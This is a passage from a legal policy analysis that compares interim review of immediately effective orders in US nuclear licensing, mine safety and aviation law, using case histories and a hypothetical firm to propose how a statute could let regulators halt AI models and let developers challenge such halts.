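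AI developers would probably face this choice often. Checking a disputed evaluation can mean getting the test logs and rerunning the experiments, which may take longer than thirty days. If the only alternative to the fast track is the ordinary timetable, a developer that needs two more weeks has to give up the deadline altogether. A statute could instead let the developer postpone the hearing by a fixed number of days and extend the final deadline by the same number.

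## Nuclear licensing: the motion to set aside immediate effectiveness

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US reactors and many users of radioactive material, from radiotherapy clinics to companies that inspect welds. Its rules have allowed immediately effective orders since 1962, but for thirty years they did not require anyone to hear a challenge quickly. In 1986, for example, the NRC suspended the licence of Advanced Medical Systems. The company answered the order on October 29, asked the agency's staff to lift the suspension, and moved for a stay when they refused. The NRC later recounted that nobody had ruled on the motion by February 2, 1987, when the staff let the company resume work in exchange for commitments.

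In 1992 the NRC created a quicker route, the motion to set aside immediate effectiveness. Unlike the aviation petition, the motion sets no fixed deadline for the reviewer and lets the recipient dispute the facts.

### From the order to the ruling

The NRC's staff investigates and issues the order. A presiding officer hears the challenge. This is usually a licensing board, a panel of the agency's own judges that normally has one legal member and two technical ones. The Commission itself, which has up to five members appointed by the President, sits above both. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.202 Orders* lays down the following steps:

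1. The staff serves an order that describes the alleged violations or hazards and gives reasons for immediate effect. The reason must be either that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that the violation was willful.
2. The recipient has 20 days from the date of the order, unless the order sets another period, to file a sworn answer that admits or denies each charge. The answer can demand a full hearing.
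3. With the answer or earlier, the recipient can file the motion. It must argue that the order, including the need for immediate effect, rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". It must give specific reasons and attach affidavits or other evidence.
4. The staff responds in writing within five days of receiving the motion.
5. The board rules "expeditiously". It may not stay the order in the meantime, even if the recipient asks.
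6. If the board upholds immediate effect, its ruling is the agency's final action on that question. If the board sets immediate effect aside, it must promptly refer the ruling to the Commission, and the order stays in force until the Commission acts.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders* (1990), the proposal that led to this procedure, gave 15 calendar days from when the motion reaches the board as the expected time for a ruling. Suppose the staff issues an order on a Monday. A recipient that files its motion that Friday would get the staff's response the following Wednesday and could hope for a ruling around 19 days after the order. If a recipient uses the full 20 days, its deadline falls on a Sunday. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules of General Applicability*, a period that ends on a weekend or holiday runs to the next working day, so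 the recipient would file 21 days after the order and wait until about day 36 for a ruling.

The 15 days are only an expectation. The general hearing rules let the Commission set a time limit where the regulations have none, so it could give a board a deadline for ruling on a particular motion, but it doesn't have to. If the board is slow, the order stays in force.

Only the recipient of an order can file the motion. Others harmed by the order can request a full hearing within the same 20 days, but they cannot challenge the order's immediate effect. A hospital that depended on a halted AI model would be in the same position under a statute copied from this one.

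The ban on stays is hardest on anyone who can't easily undo what an order requires. In 1992 the NRC staff ordered Joseph Fisher, a physician, to transfer radioactive material to an authorised recipient, and he asked the NRC to set aside the order's immediate effect. Moore and Zobler (1992) answered for the staff that November in *NRC Staff's Response to Joseph L. Fisher's, M.D. Request to Set Aside*. A doctor who has already handed over the material gains little from winning such a motion unless he gets it back. Likewise, once a developer has deleted an AI model as ordered, any later ruling would be pointless.

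### What counts as adequate evidence

The board must uphold an order's immediate effect if "adequate evidence" supports it. Under the 1990 proposal, the staff has adequate evidence when it has reasonably trustworthy information that would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe either that the charge of willful misconduct is true or that the ordered action is necessary to protect the public. The Commission compared this to probable cause, the standard police must meet to make an arrest or get a search warrant.

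An affidavit from a knowledgeable NRC official can be enough, even if the official did not witness the events. The board must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the staff and draw every inference in the staff's favour, without weighing the affidavit against the recipient's evidence. At the merits hearing, however, the staff must show that its account is more likely than not to be true, and the board weighs the recipient's evidence against the staff's.

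Evidence is adequate, rather than mere suspicion, if it gives the staff trustworthy information about particular facts. An uncorroborated anonymous tip that a technician skips radiation checks would be mere suspicion. An inspector's sworn account of interviews with two of the technician's coworkers who saw it happen would probably be adequate, even though the inspector did not see it. A sworn denial by the technician would probably not change that result.

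The Commission took the standard from two appeals court decisions about suspending companies from bidding on government contracts, *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972) and *Transco Security v. Freeman* (1981). The comparison is imperfect because a suspended contractor loses one customer, though perhaps its largest, while a suspended licensee may have to stop work altogether. The 1990 proposal also relied on there being little risk of error, but gave no figures on how often the staff's orders are wrong.

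A licensing board put the standard differently in a 2005 case about the Safety Light Corporation. It required "reliable, probative, and substantial (but not preponderant) evidence" that the company had violated a requirement, and that the violation was either willful or dangerous enough to need immediate action. This sounds a little stricter than probable cause, though it is unclear whether it would change many results. The board's version also requires a violation, whereas the regulation allows an order based on a potentially hazardous condition even if nobody has broken a rule. An AI statute should make clear that a violation is not necessary, because a halt may well follow a test that reveals an unexpected capability in a model whose developer has complied with every requirement.

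For AI developers, the adequate evidence standard would be better than the aviation standard, but perhaps only slightly. Suppose a regulator halts a model because of a test result, and the developer can show from the logs that the evaluators tested a different model. A licensing board, unlike an aviation judge, could find that the order rested on error and lift its immediate effect. But if the evaluators tested the right model and the developer's experts interpreted its output differently, the regulator would probably win, because the board does not decide which side's experts are more convincing.

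### Who has to prove what

The recipient of the order has the burden of going forward, and the staff has the burden of persuasion. The 1990 proposal said so, and a licensing board confirmed it in 2002 in *United Evaluation Services*. But the regulation itself did not say so, which caused trouble in David Geisen's case.

On January 4, 2006, the NRC barred Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, from the nuclear industry for five years. It charged that he had helped submit information to the agency that he knew was incomplete or inaccurate. He never challenged the order's immediate effect, but in 2009 Judge Farrar, a board member in the case, observed that the regulation seemed to put the burden on the order's target. The target apparently had to address the merits as well, "all in 20 days, unless extended".

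The Commission told its lawyers to clarify the split burden, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) added it to the regulation. The recipient must now produce evidence that the order lacks adequate support. The staff must then persuade the board that adequate evidence supports the grounds for the order and that immediate effect is warranted. The agency described this as a clarification of existing law. Because the split burden took 23 years to reach the regulation's text, anyone drafting a statute on AI halt orders would do well to include the burdens from the start.

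A recipient that files no evidence loses the motion. If it files some, the staff must persuade the board that the staff has adequate evidence, or the recipient wins. This is better for the recipient than the aviation procedure, where doubt probably favours the agency. But the staff need only show that a cautious person would have grounds to believe the charge, so it may still have enough evidence when the affidavits conflict.

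Two industry groups, the Nuclear Energy Institute and the STARS Alliance, commented on this part of the rule. They asked for changes that went well beyond a clarification, and the Commission adopted none of those. It replied that existing rules already dealt with some of them and that the others were beyond the scope of the rulemaking.

Their most important request was that the staff give the recipient the investigators' report and all the evidence. Pilots have been entitled to the FAA's investigation report since 2012. Without a similar right, a recipient of an NRC order may have to explain what is wrong with evidence it has not seen. This would be a serious problem for an AI developer, which could hardly rebut an evaluation without the prompts, outputs and exact model version that the evaluators used.

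The groups also objected to letting willfulness alone justify immediate effect. The NRC reasonably answers that it depends on licensees' honesty, and that a licensee that deliberately breaks the rules may also be hiding other problems. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own test reports could make the same argument. Still, a deliberate paperwork violation from two years ago does not show that anyone is in danger this week. A statute could treat willfulness as evidence of danger and still require the regulator to explain why the halt cannot wait for a hearing.

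### When witnesses can testify

Either side can ask for live testimony, but only when filing the motion or the response to it. The board can also order testimony on its own initiative. The test is whether testimony would help the board decide the motion. The 1990 proposal set a stricter test, allowing a board to take evidence at a hearing only if the written record was inadequate, which the Commission expected to be rare.

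The board can allow cross-examination, but it can't issue subpoenas or order discovery (the exchange of documents and other evidence before a hearing). Under the same rules, an AI developer could have its own engineer testify and perhaps question the regulator's witness, but it couldn't force a particular evaluator to appear.

The staff may also respond through witnesses, without filing anything in writing first. The industry groups feared that this would let the staff "ambush" the recipient. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that witnesses who tell the whole truth should have little need to know the staff's response in advance. That may be true of a witness describing what she did on a certain day, but it is a poor answer for an expert who has to check the staff's calculations before she can say what is wrong with them.

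Asking for witnesses can also slow the review. If the board refuses the request, the staff has five days from the refusal to respond in writing. The Commission did not expect live testimony to cause delay, and added that a delay would not endanger the public because the order would still be in force. That is correct, but it also means that any delay harms the recipient. The NRC can allow witnesses at this stage partly because, unlike the aviation board, it has no five-day deadline.

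### A win that has to wait for the Commission

A nuclear licensee that wins its motion remains bound by the order until the Commission acts on the board's ruling, whereas a pilot whose petition succeeds can fly again at once. Section 2.202 sets no deadline for the Commission to act. The two industry groups asked that the ruling take effect unless the staff applied for a stay and the Commission granted one, but the Commission declined this too.

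The referral is sensible because lifting a sound order could injure people within hours, and the Commission is responsible for preventing that. But a recipient can persuade an expert board that the staff lacks even adequate evidence and still be shut down for weeks. In one respect it could be worse off than a recipient that lost, who can normally go to court because a ruling against the recipient is final agency action. The recipient that won has nothing final to appeal while it waits for the Commission.

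It is hard to say how often this happens, because there seems to be no public count of motions and their outcomes. The 2015 rule cites *United Evaluation Services* and *Safety Light* for the legal test but does not mention how either motion ended. Without a count, the procedure's record does not show that a board and the Commission together can correct a mistaken order quickly.

### Delays in the full hearing

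The merits hearing must also be "expeditious", again with no set deadline. It involves much more work than the motion, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Rules for Formal Adjudications* apply to enforcement cases unless the parties agree otherwise. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1994) in the case of James Bauer, a physician, is one example of the pace. The staff barred Bauer from NRC-licensed activities with immediate effect on May 10, 1994, and on December 9, seven months later, the board was still ruling on motions that came before discovery.

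The full hearing can produce a more precise remedy, though. In a case involving Fewell Geotechnical Engineering, the staff had barred a radiographer from working under the company's licence for three years. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the licensing board modified the order after considering the merits, but the case became moot before the appeal ended. It is worth giving those who review AI halt orders the same power to modify orders that go too far.

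The staff, or any other party, can ask the board to postpone the merits hearing for good cause. In 1990, the Commission gave the example of a criminal investigation. A hearing might expose the evidence before the Justice Department could bring charges, so the board may put the case on hold for a reasonable time. The staff may also want time to finish its own investigation. After the NRC suspended the licence of Oncology Services, the staff asked for three delays to complete its investigations of a November 1992 incident and related matters. The board granted the first in March 1993 by postponing discovery, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

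The regulation limits any delay to what is consistent with the due process rights of the recipient and other affected parties. According to the 1990 proposal, the board must balance the competing interests when deciding how long to wait, and its power to postpone does not cover the motion to set aside immediate effectiveness. Excluding the motion is the more useful limit because it guarantees the recipient one early ruling even if prosecutors delay everything else, although the standard for that ruling favours the staff.

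Geisen didn't file the motion, and his merits hearing was slow. Like the horse trainer in *Barchi*, he had served most of his penalty before anyone decided whether the agency had proved its charge. The board ruled against the staff on August 28, 2009, more than three and a half years into his five-year ban. The staff asked the Commission to review the decision, and the Commission affirmed it in 2010. In the meantime, a federal jury had convicted Geisen of submitting false statements to the NRC, so it isn't obvious that the order against him was mistaken. The verdict didn't settle the NRC's case, however, because the jury could have convicted him for deliberately avoiding the truth, while the NRC's rule required actual knowledge.

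The NRC has been speeding up other hearings. Its *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), published in April, did not change section 2.202. The only hearing rule it changed in the same part of the regulations defines which proceedings the general rules cover. The NRC last amended section 2.202 on March 30, but the section's procedure for challenging immediate effect has not changed since 2015.

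A larger reform began that March, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed firm schedules for contested licensing hearings. The Commission expected enforcement cases to be "only minimally impacted", but one proposed change could affect recipients of orders. It would normally allow extensions of time only for extraordinary events outside a party's control, such as illness or bad weather, so a recipient could not get more than 20 days to answer an order just because the case was complicated.

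The agency announced the final version on October 30. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that notices of licensing hearings must now give a standard completion date, and that most cases should take about a year. So the NRC is willing to commit to dates in complicated technical disputes. Unless the final rule went further than the proposal, however, a company whose licence the staff has suspended still will not know when to expect a decision.

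## Mining: temporary relief from orders that close a mine

A mine operator who wants a closure order suspended has to persuade a different agency from the one that issued it. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the Department of Labor, inspects US mines and can order people out of them. Challenges go to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC, or the review commission), an independent body that decides disputes under the Mine Act of 1977. An administrative law judge hears the case. The five commissioners can review the judge's decision if at least two of them vote to, and the loser can then go to a federal appeals court. In aviation, too, one agency issues the order and another reviews it. The timetable is closer to the nuclear one, because there is no deadline for an interim ruling.

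In mining law, interim review goes by the name of temporary relief. Whether an operator can get it depends partly on which section of the Act the inspector used:

- Section 104 deals with broken rules. The inspector issues a citation and sets a time for fixing the problem. If the operator misses the deadline, the inspector can issue a withdrawal order, which clears everyone out of the affected area.
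- Section 103(k) deals with accidents. An inspector who is at the mine can issue whatever orders he thinks will keep people safe.
- Section 107(a) deals with imminent danger. The inspector must clear the area until the danger has passed, even if nobody has broken a rule.

An AI statute might need all three powers, because the regulator could face a developer that has ignored a deadline to fix a known fault, a model that has just caused an incident, or a test result suggesting that an incident is about to happen.

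### What the operator has to show

Section 105(b)(2), which appears in the U.S. Code's *Procedure for enforcement*, sets three requirements for temporary relief. The review commission must have held a hearing at which every party could speak. The applicant must show a "substantial likelihood" of winning the case. And the relief must "not adversely affect the health and safety of miners". Even if all three are met, the review commission "may" grant relief but doesn't have to, and it can attach conditions.

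The judge cannot quickly decide the request on written filings alone, because a hearing is required. A pilot can win a stay with a letter and some attachments, but a mine operator has to wait for a hearing even if the inspector's order names the wrong tunnel. However, the judge can issue subpoenas, which a nuclear licensing board cannot do at the interim stage, so the operator has a better chance of questioning the inspector who closed the mine.

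The operator has the burden of showing a substantial likelihood of winning when it has little evidence. In an ordinary contest, discovery can't begin until the Labor Department has answered the operator's challenge. The department has 20 days to answer if the order came under section 104, and another 25 days to reply to written questions, unless the judge shortens the time. An operator that applies for temporary relief in the first week may therefore have to challenge evidence it hasn't seen.

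In FMSHRC's *Thunder Basin Coal Company v. Secretary of Labor* (1994), MSHA had given a coal company fifteen minutes to post a notice naming the miners' representative, and issued a section 104 order when the time ran out. The order closed no part of the mine. The company complained that fifteen minutes was too short. The commissioners held that a company can seek temporary relief from any order under section 104, but they denied it here because the company had not shown that the commissioners were likely to find fifteen minutes unreasonable. The case suggests a fairly high bar, since nobody's safety obviously depended on the notice, although the commissioners gave hardly any reasons. They ruled within eleven days of the company's petition, so an appeal on an interim question can be quick.

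The safety condition is probably the hardest to meet, because under section 105(b)(2) even a small added risk to miners defeats the application, however much the closure costs. A court considering an injunction, by contrast, weighs the harm to each side. An operator who wants to reopen an area that MSHA closed as dangerous has to show that reopening it would add no danger, which is usually what the two sides disagree about. The operator's best chance may be to ask for something narrow, such as permission to retrieve equipment.

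The operator's losses are not a factor in the test for temporary relief. When a party asks for a stay during an appeal, the review commission applies a separate four-factor test, and one of the factors is irreparable harm to that party (FMSHRC, 2020). An applicant for temporary relief does not have to prove such harm, and proving it would not help. If a legislature copied the conditions for temporary relief into an AI law and replaced miners with the public, a developer could almost never win a stay that allowed it to release a model, since any release adds some risk to somebody. A drafter who wants interim review to correct mistakes would need a softer condition, such as requiring that the stay not add a substantial risk.

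### The missing deadline and the expedited hearing

Congress told the review commission to provide a procedure for "expedited consideration" of these applications. Under FMSHRC's *Procedural Rules* (2026), the operator can apply at any time before the order becomes final, must state exactly what relief it wants, and can attach affidavits. Anyone who opposes the application has four working days after receiving it to respond. The rules set no deadline for the hearing or the ruling, and the order stays in force in the meantime.

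The review commission does commit to dates in other urgent cases. When a miner complains that an operator fired him for reporting a hazard, the Labor Department can apply to put him back to work while the case continues. The operator has ten days to ask for a hearing, the judge must normally hold it within ten days of the request, and the ruling is due seven days later, so the miner can expect an answer in about four weeks. The judge decides only whether the complaint is frivolous, which is much easier than deciding whether a mine roof will hold. A legislature that wants a firm deadline for ruling on temporary relief from AI halt orders could make the deadline more realistic by narrowing the question in a similar way.

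A mine operator can also contest the order within 30 days and can ask orally for an expedited hearing on the merits. The hearing can then take place on four days' notice, or less if everyone agrees, instead of the usual twenty. At that hearing the Labor Department has the burden of justifying the order, whereas an operator applying for temporary relief has to show that it will probably win.

Temporary relief and expedited review both require a hearing, so an operator that can get a merits hearing in the second week has little reason to prefer temporary relief. It can file for both, as Clinchfield Coal did in a ventilation dispute that reached the commissioners in 1989, according to FMSHRC. However, the judge can refuse to expedite the merits hearing.

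### A year to find out whether Performance Coal could apply

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. ELR's *Performance Coal Co. v. Federal Mine Safety & Review Commission* (2011) recounts that MSHA took control of the mine within hours, using an accident order under section 103(k). A few months later, MSHA modified the order to add rules for the investigation that limited how many representatives of the operator, Performance Coal, could accompany investigators underground and what they could do there.

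The company applied for temporary relief on June 28. A judge denied it on July 8 without considering whether the restrictions were justified, because a 1989 precedent allowed such relief only from section 104 orders. The company petitioned the commissioners on July 21, and they upheld the denial on August 17 by three votes to two.

Section 105(b)(2) allows relief when MSHA changes or ends "any order", and also from an order "issued under section 104". The dispute was over whether the words "issued under section 104" limit both halves of that sentence. Jordan, Cohen and Nakamura (2010), in *Secretary of Labor v. Performance Coal Company*, concluded that they do. They pointed out that otherwise a company could not seek relief from an accident order when MSHA issued it but could once MSHA changed it. They also thought it unwise for judges to second-guess MSHA at a disaster site where conditions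 kept changing.

The two dissenters, Duffy and Young, called the provision "a marvel of Congressional clarity". They argued that the limit applied only to the second half, noting that Congress had numbered the halves separately in the 1969 version of the law. They would still have allowed an operator relief only against a clear abuse of discretion, such as a restriction for which MSHA gave no safety reason, or for short and limited work needed to protect miners.

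On June 10, 2011, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) sided with the dissenters. Justia's *Performance Coal Co. v. Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission* (2011) summarises the holding as allowing an operator to seek temporary relief from a change to any order, including an accident order. Performance Coal had applied for relief 347 days earlier. The decision confirmed that it was entitled to apply, but the company still had no ruling on whether the restrictions should be lifted.

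A clearer sentence in the statute would have prevented most of that delay. The rule that emerged would also be awkward to copy for AI halts. An AI regulator would probably revise a halt several times as it learned more, and under this rule the developer could seek interim review of each revision but apparently not of the original order. A regulator could therefore avoid review by leaving a bad order unchanged. An AI statute should let the recipient challenge the original halt as well as any later change to it.

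The provision covers the termination of an order, so it can also help the people the order protects. The dissenters wanted miners' representatives to be able to challenge a decision that lifted restrictions too soon, and the Act lets those representatives contest the termination of a section 104 order. In nuclear cases, by contrast, only the recipient of an order can file the motion for interim review.

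### No interim review of an imminent danger

After *Performance Coal*, the availability of temporary relief looks like this:

| Order | From the review commission | From an appeals court reviewing its decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citation under section 104(a) or 104(f) | No | No |
| Withdrawal order under section 104 | Yes | Yes |
| Accident order, as first issued | Apparently not | Yes |
| Change to an accident order | Yes | Yes |
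| Imminent-danger order, as first issued | No | No |
| Change to an imminent-danger order | Probably yes | No |

Operators cannot get interim review of imminent-danger orders, the most urgent kind, from either the review commission or the courts. Section 107(e)(1), which Duffy and Young quoted in their dissent, provides that "the Commission and the courts may not grant temporary relief" from such an order. The U.S. Code's *Judicial review of Commission orders* separately bars appeals courts from granting temporary relief from decisions about these orders. The operator's only protection is that the commission must offer a full hearing "forthwith", though the ordinary rules allow the Labor Department 15 days just to answer the challenge.

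The argument for this is that if a judge wrongly lifts the order, miners may die before anyone can correct her, whereas if she wrongly leaves it in force, the operator only loses production. The order also lasts only as long as the danger, which may be over before a hearing could begin. Jordan and colleagues gave the example of an inspector who evacuates one section of a mine and then realises that the danger extends to all of it. They did not want a company to litigate the wider evacuation while miners were still inside.

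But whether the operator gets interim review depends on how the inspector classifies the hazard. If he calls a cracked roof an imminent danger instead of a violation that the operator must fix by Friday, no judge can suspend his order, and no one reviews the classification until the merits hearing. Congress could have allowed interim review in both cases, as its surface mining law of the same year provides an interim ruling within five days even when the inspector has found an imminent threat.

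Events at Pattison Sand, which mines sandstone for fracking in Clayton, Iowa, support both sides. On August 3, 2011, MSHA closed the mine with an imminent-danger order because of falling rock. The order lasted until October, when the company and MSHA agreed on a safety plan. Under the plan, Pattison would put bolts and mesh under weak parts of the roof, but not where at least four feet of hard caprock lay overhead.

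*Pattison Sand Company, LLC v. Secretary of Labor* (McCarthy 2011), the judge's decision in a later dispute at the mine, records MSHA roof expert Christopher Mark's comment on the settlement that the agency had wanted bolts throughout the mine but didn't think it had enough data to win that in court. A judge who considered in August which side was likely to win might well have suspended the order. Yet on November 7, about a month after MSHA approved the plan, 20 to 30 tons of caprock fell onto an excavator, whose driver was unhurt because he was in a protected cab. MSHA had been right about the danger before it could prove it, and AI regulators may often be in that position. But the company had also spent two months under an order whose supporters doubted they had enough evidence for the remedy they wanted.

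### Pattison Sand's thirty-four days

After the November fall, MSHA issued an accident order that closed the unbolted southern areas, which made up most of the underground mine. This time the company asked for an emergency hearing.

| Date | Days since the order | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 9, 2011 | 0 | MSHA issues the order |
| November 11 | 2 | Pattison asks for an emergency hearing |
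| November 16 | 7 | The judge holds a conference call and sets a date |
| November 18 | 9 | Hearing in Washington, D.C. |
| December 2 | 23 | Briefs due |
| December 9 | 30 | Pattison asks to send its experts into the closed area |
| December 13 | 34 | The judge upholds the order and denies temporary relief |
| July 31, 2012 | 265 | An appeals court upholds the order but allows the review commission to modify it |

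It took nine days to get witnesses from the Midwest in front of a judge, which is fast for a dispute about rock mechanics. The judge took another 25 days to decide, 14 of them for the transcript and briefs. Pattison had asked him to rule without briefs, but he refused. Aviation judges normally announce a decision at the end of the hearing, which would have saved most of the 25 days.

Pattison had also asked for temporary relief. The judge heard argument on that request on November 18, postponed his ruling, and denied it along with everything else on December 13, so the company never got an interim ruling. This is a risk whenever the same judge handles both stages and has no deadline for the first, because he can reasonably decide to finish the whole case instead.

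The company claimed to be losing $20,000 to $50,000 a day, which comes to $680,000 to $1.7 million by the date of the decision. The Labor Department's lawyer later told the appeals court that Pattison had mined more at the surface and bolted new areas, and that production had returned to at least its earlier level. If so, a recipient's early estimate of an order's cost deserves some scepticism.

At the hearing, Mark said the fall showed that caprock could not be trusted anywhere in the mine. Pattison's expert blamed water from a nearby gully and called it a "quantum leap" to demand bolts everywhere. The judge believed Mark and upheld the order, which he thought he had no power to narrow. He cancelled the citation that MSHA had issued with it, because the company had been following an approved plan and had no warning that the plan was inadequate.

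The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Iowa, disagreed on that last point. Murphy (2012), in *Pattison Sand Company, LLC v. Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission*, agreed with the judge that a roof fall can be an "accident" even if it injures nobody, and that MSHA's order was not arbitrary. But she held, over one dissent, that the review commission could reduce the area the order covered or let the experts in, and she sent those requests back. A judge who believes he must uphold or cancel the whole order will probably uphold it if any part is clearly justified. The company needed more than eight months to establish that the commission could modify the order, so a statute on AI halts should state that power expressly.

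In November MSHA had let up to four people into the closed area for a total of 20 hours. In December Pattison wanted its experts to install monitors and run tests there, but MSHA refused because the roof might fall on them, and the judge also refused. The order was therefore keeping the company from gathering evidence to challenge it. An AI halt order that barred the developer from running the model at all would have the same effect, because the developer could not repeat the test that led to the halt. Running an isolated copy under supervision will usually be safer than sending engineers under a loose roof, and a halt order could allow it from the start.

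### An order that ends before the case does

Many orders end before any of these procedures can finish. On February 24, 2018, a miner fell ill at M-Class Mining's coal mine in Macedonia, Illinois, and a hospital doctor reported that he had carbon monoxide poisoning. An MSHA inspector reached the mine at 10:43 that night and issued an accident order twelve minutes later. He then checked the gas readings, which were normal, and let mining resume after about two and a half hours.

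Rajkovich, Young and Althen describe what followed in *Secretary of Labor v. M-Class Mining, LLC*. On February 26 MSHA changed the order so that it took an air compressor out of service. Its investigators found no sign that the compressor had leaked gas, but the agency insisted on a written plan for preventing exposure and rejected the company's first draft. M-Class contested the order on March 15 and asked for an expedited hearing. The judge refused on March 30. Five days later MSHA ended the order and returned the compressor.

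M-Class continued the case because the order still recorded an accident that the company said had never happened. The judge upheld the order in January 2019, finding that MSHA had acted reasonably on what it knew that night. In August 2020 the commissioners reversed him by three votes to two, considering evidence that MSHA had gathered later. The commission also held that an operator can contest an order after it has ended. Otherwise, it argued, MSHA could drop an order whenever an operator sued and "act with temporal impunity" at the next mine.

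The D.C. Circuit vacated that decision in June 2021. Henderson (2021), in *Secretary of Labor v. M-Class Mining, LLC*, held that the case was moot, meaning that there was no live dispute left to decide, because MSHA could not base a later citation or penalty on the ended order and any harm to the company's reputation was too speculative. Courts make an exception for short-lived actions that are likely to happen again to the same party, but she thought the facts were too unusual for the exception to apply. In *Performance Coal*, by contrast, the order was still in force when the court ruled, after more than sixty modifications. Henderson left open the possibility that other challenges to ended orders might succeed.

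The court also cancelled the original order, so M-Class cleared its record after three years but never got a lasting ruling on whether MSHA had been wrong. A two-week AI halt could escape review in the same way. The Constitution limits federal courts to live disputes, but as the commissioners noted, that limit does not strictly apply to agencies. A legislature could therefore require an agency reviewer to finish a case after the halt ends, at least when the developer asks. The regulator would then learn whether its evidence had been good enough, even if no court could hear the appeal.

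The disagreement between the judge and the commissioners suggests that a drafter should also specify which evidence a reviewer considers. As in *Gilbert v. Homar*, the grounds for an order can disappear while it is in force, so a reviewer deciding whether a halt should continue needs to consider the newer evidence. What the regulator knew when it issued the order matters more for deciding whether it acted improperly.

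### Pay for idled miners

Miners also lose wages when a mine closes, and section 111 of the Act makes the operator cover part of that loss without waiting for a review. Under the U.S. Code's *Entitlement of miners to full compensation* (2024), miners sent home because of an accident, withdrawal or imminent-danger order get full pay for the rest of their shift, whatever a reviewer later decides. If the order is still in force when the next shift starts, miners on that shift get up to four hours' pay.

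Miners can get up to a week's pay if MSHA closed the mine under section 104 or 107 because the operator broke a mandatory safety standard. The pay is due only after an expedited public hearing and after the order becomes final. According to PolicyRisk's *Mineral Lands and Mining*, an operator that defies an order must pay everyone it should have kept out, in addition to their wages for any work they did.

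The week's pay gives an operator a reason to keep contesting an order after the mine reopens, because what it owes depends on the result. That might also keep the case from becoming moot. M-Class had no such stake, because an accident order under section 103(k) cannot trigger that payment. An operator owes the pay for the first two shifts even if the inspector was wrong, and section 111 provides no way to recover it.

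An AI halt would leave few employees unpaid, because most engineers are salaried. The closer equivalent to an unpaid miner is a customer who has paid for a service that stops overnight. A statute could require the developer to refund customers for the first few days in every case and leave larger claims until the merits review, so the interim reviewer would not have to consider them.

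## The same order under each procedure, and what each gives up for speed

Suppose a company called Carrow repairs aircraft, X-rays welds with a radioactive source and runs a small quarry, so the FAA, the NRC or MSHA could close one of its sites. The regulator gave Carrow until Friday to replace a faulty safety gauge. On Monday morning an inspector serves an order that closes the site at once, because he says he found the old gauge still in use on Saturday. Carrow's technician says she replaced it on Thursday. Carrow challenges the order the same day and attaches her sworn statement.

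In the table, Monday is day 0. The mining column is based on an order under section 104, because Carrow could not get an interim ruling on an imminent-danger order.

| | Aviation | Nuclear | Mining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interim question | Would suspending the order during the appeal probably endanger aviation safety? | Does adequate evidence support the order and its immediate effect? | Will Carrow probably win, and would relief leave miners just as safe? |
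| Facts assumed | Everything the order alleges | None, but the board reads the evidence in the staff's favour | None |
| Who must prove what | Neither side, formally; doubt probably favours the FAA | Carrow produces evidence first, then the staff must persuade | Carrow must prove both points |
| Earliest interim ruling to expect | Day 7 (a deadline) | About day 15 (an expectation) | Second week, judging by past cases (no deadline) |
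| Latest final decision | Day 60, or day 70 if Carrow skips the petition and takes all ten days to appeal | No limit | No limit |
| Further appeal | None on the interim ruling; a federal court after the final decision | A court if Carrow loses the motion; automatic referral to the Commission if it wins | The commissioners, if two of them agree to hear it, then a federal appeals court |

Even if the technician is right, Carrow will probably lose the first ruling under the aviation and nuclear procedures. The aviation judge has to accept that the old gauge was in use. The nuclear board can read the technician's statement but will not weigh it against the inspector's. A mining judge can hear both and decide whom to believe, but nobody can tell Carrow when that will happen.

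### What the procedures trade for time

The aviation procedure saves time mainly by having the judge consider only the danger and leaving the facts for the full case. This can leave an order in force even when it goes too far. If Carrow has six hangars and one bad gauge, and the order closes all six, the judge may reasonably find that suspending the order would be unsafe, but he has no way to reopen the five hangars without the bad gauge.

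Assuming the agency's facts are true saves even more time, because nobody has to find witnesses or check records. But the recipient then can't challenge an order by disproving a fact it rests on, however easy that would be.

Deciding on papers avoids the wait for a hearing. It works well when the mistake is visible in a document, but fails when the official who signed the order is honestly mistaken and would have admitted it under questioning. The inspector's affidavit may say that he found the old gauge in use, but Carrow's lawyer can ask him for its serial number only at a hearing.

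Nuclear and mining cases also place the first burden on the recipient. This screens out hopeless challenges and gives the agency something specific to answer, which helps explain how the NRC's staff can respond in five days. The flawed orders that this review misses are those whose flaw only the agency can document. For example, if the inspector's test equipment was out of calibration, the calibration certificate would be in the agency's files, and Carrow would have no evidence to attach to a challenge in the first week.

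Assuming that the agency's facts are true harms the recipient more than the other trade-offs do. The duty to produce evidence first probably does the least harm, if the agency hands over its file with the order.

### The wrong company, and a danger that has passed

In another version of the example, the mistake is about who owned the old gauge. It was in use on Saturday, but it belonged to Carrow Brothers, a different company on the same industrial estate.

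In principle, nuclear procedure handles this best, because "error" is one of the listed grounds for the motion and a lease or an equipment register could prove it. But the board's ruling would not reopen the site until the Commission acted. A mining judge would also see quickly that Carrow was likely to win, though only after a hearing. In aviation, Carrow can attach the lease to its petition, as NTSB (2014) confirmed, but the judge has to assume that Carrow used the gauge because the order alleges it. An FAA lawyer who read the lease might well withdraw the order that week. Otherwise, Carrow would have to wait for the full hearing.

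In the other variation, the inspector was right about everything, but Carrow installed a new gauge on Monday afternoon. The aviation procedure handles this case best because the judge asks what would happen if she suspended the order now, so she can accept both the inspector's account and the receipt for the new gauge. The FAA could still reply that a company that ignored one deadline will ignore others.

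The nuclear motion fits this case badly. Under eCFR's *Orders*, the recipient argues that the order is "not based on adequate evidence", but the evidence on Monday morning was adequate. The staff must also show that immediate effect "is warranted", and Carrow could argue that it no longer is. But if Carrow missed the Friday deadline on purpose, willfulness alone can justify immediate effect. The mining test fits no better, because Carrow must show that it will probably win a case about an order that was correct.

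| What went wrong | Aviation | Nuclear | Mining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
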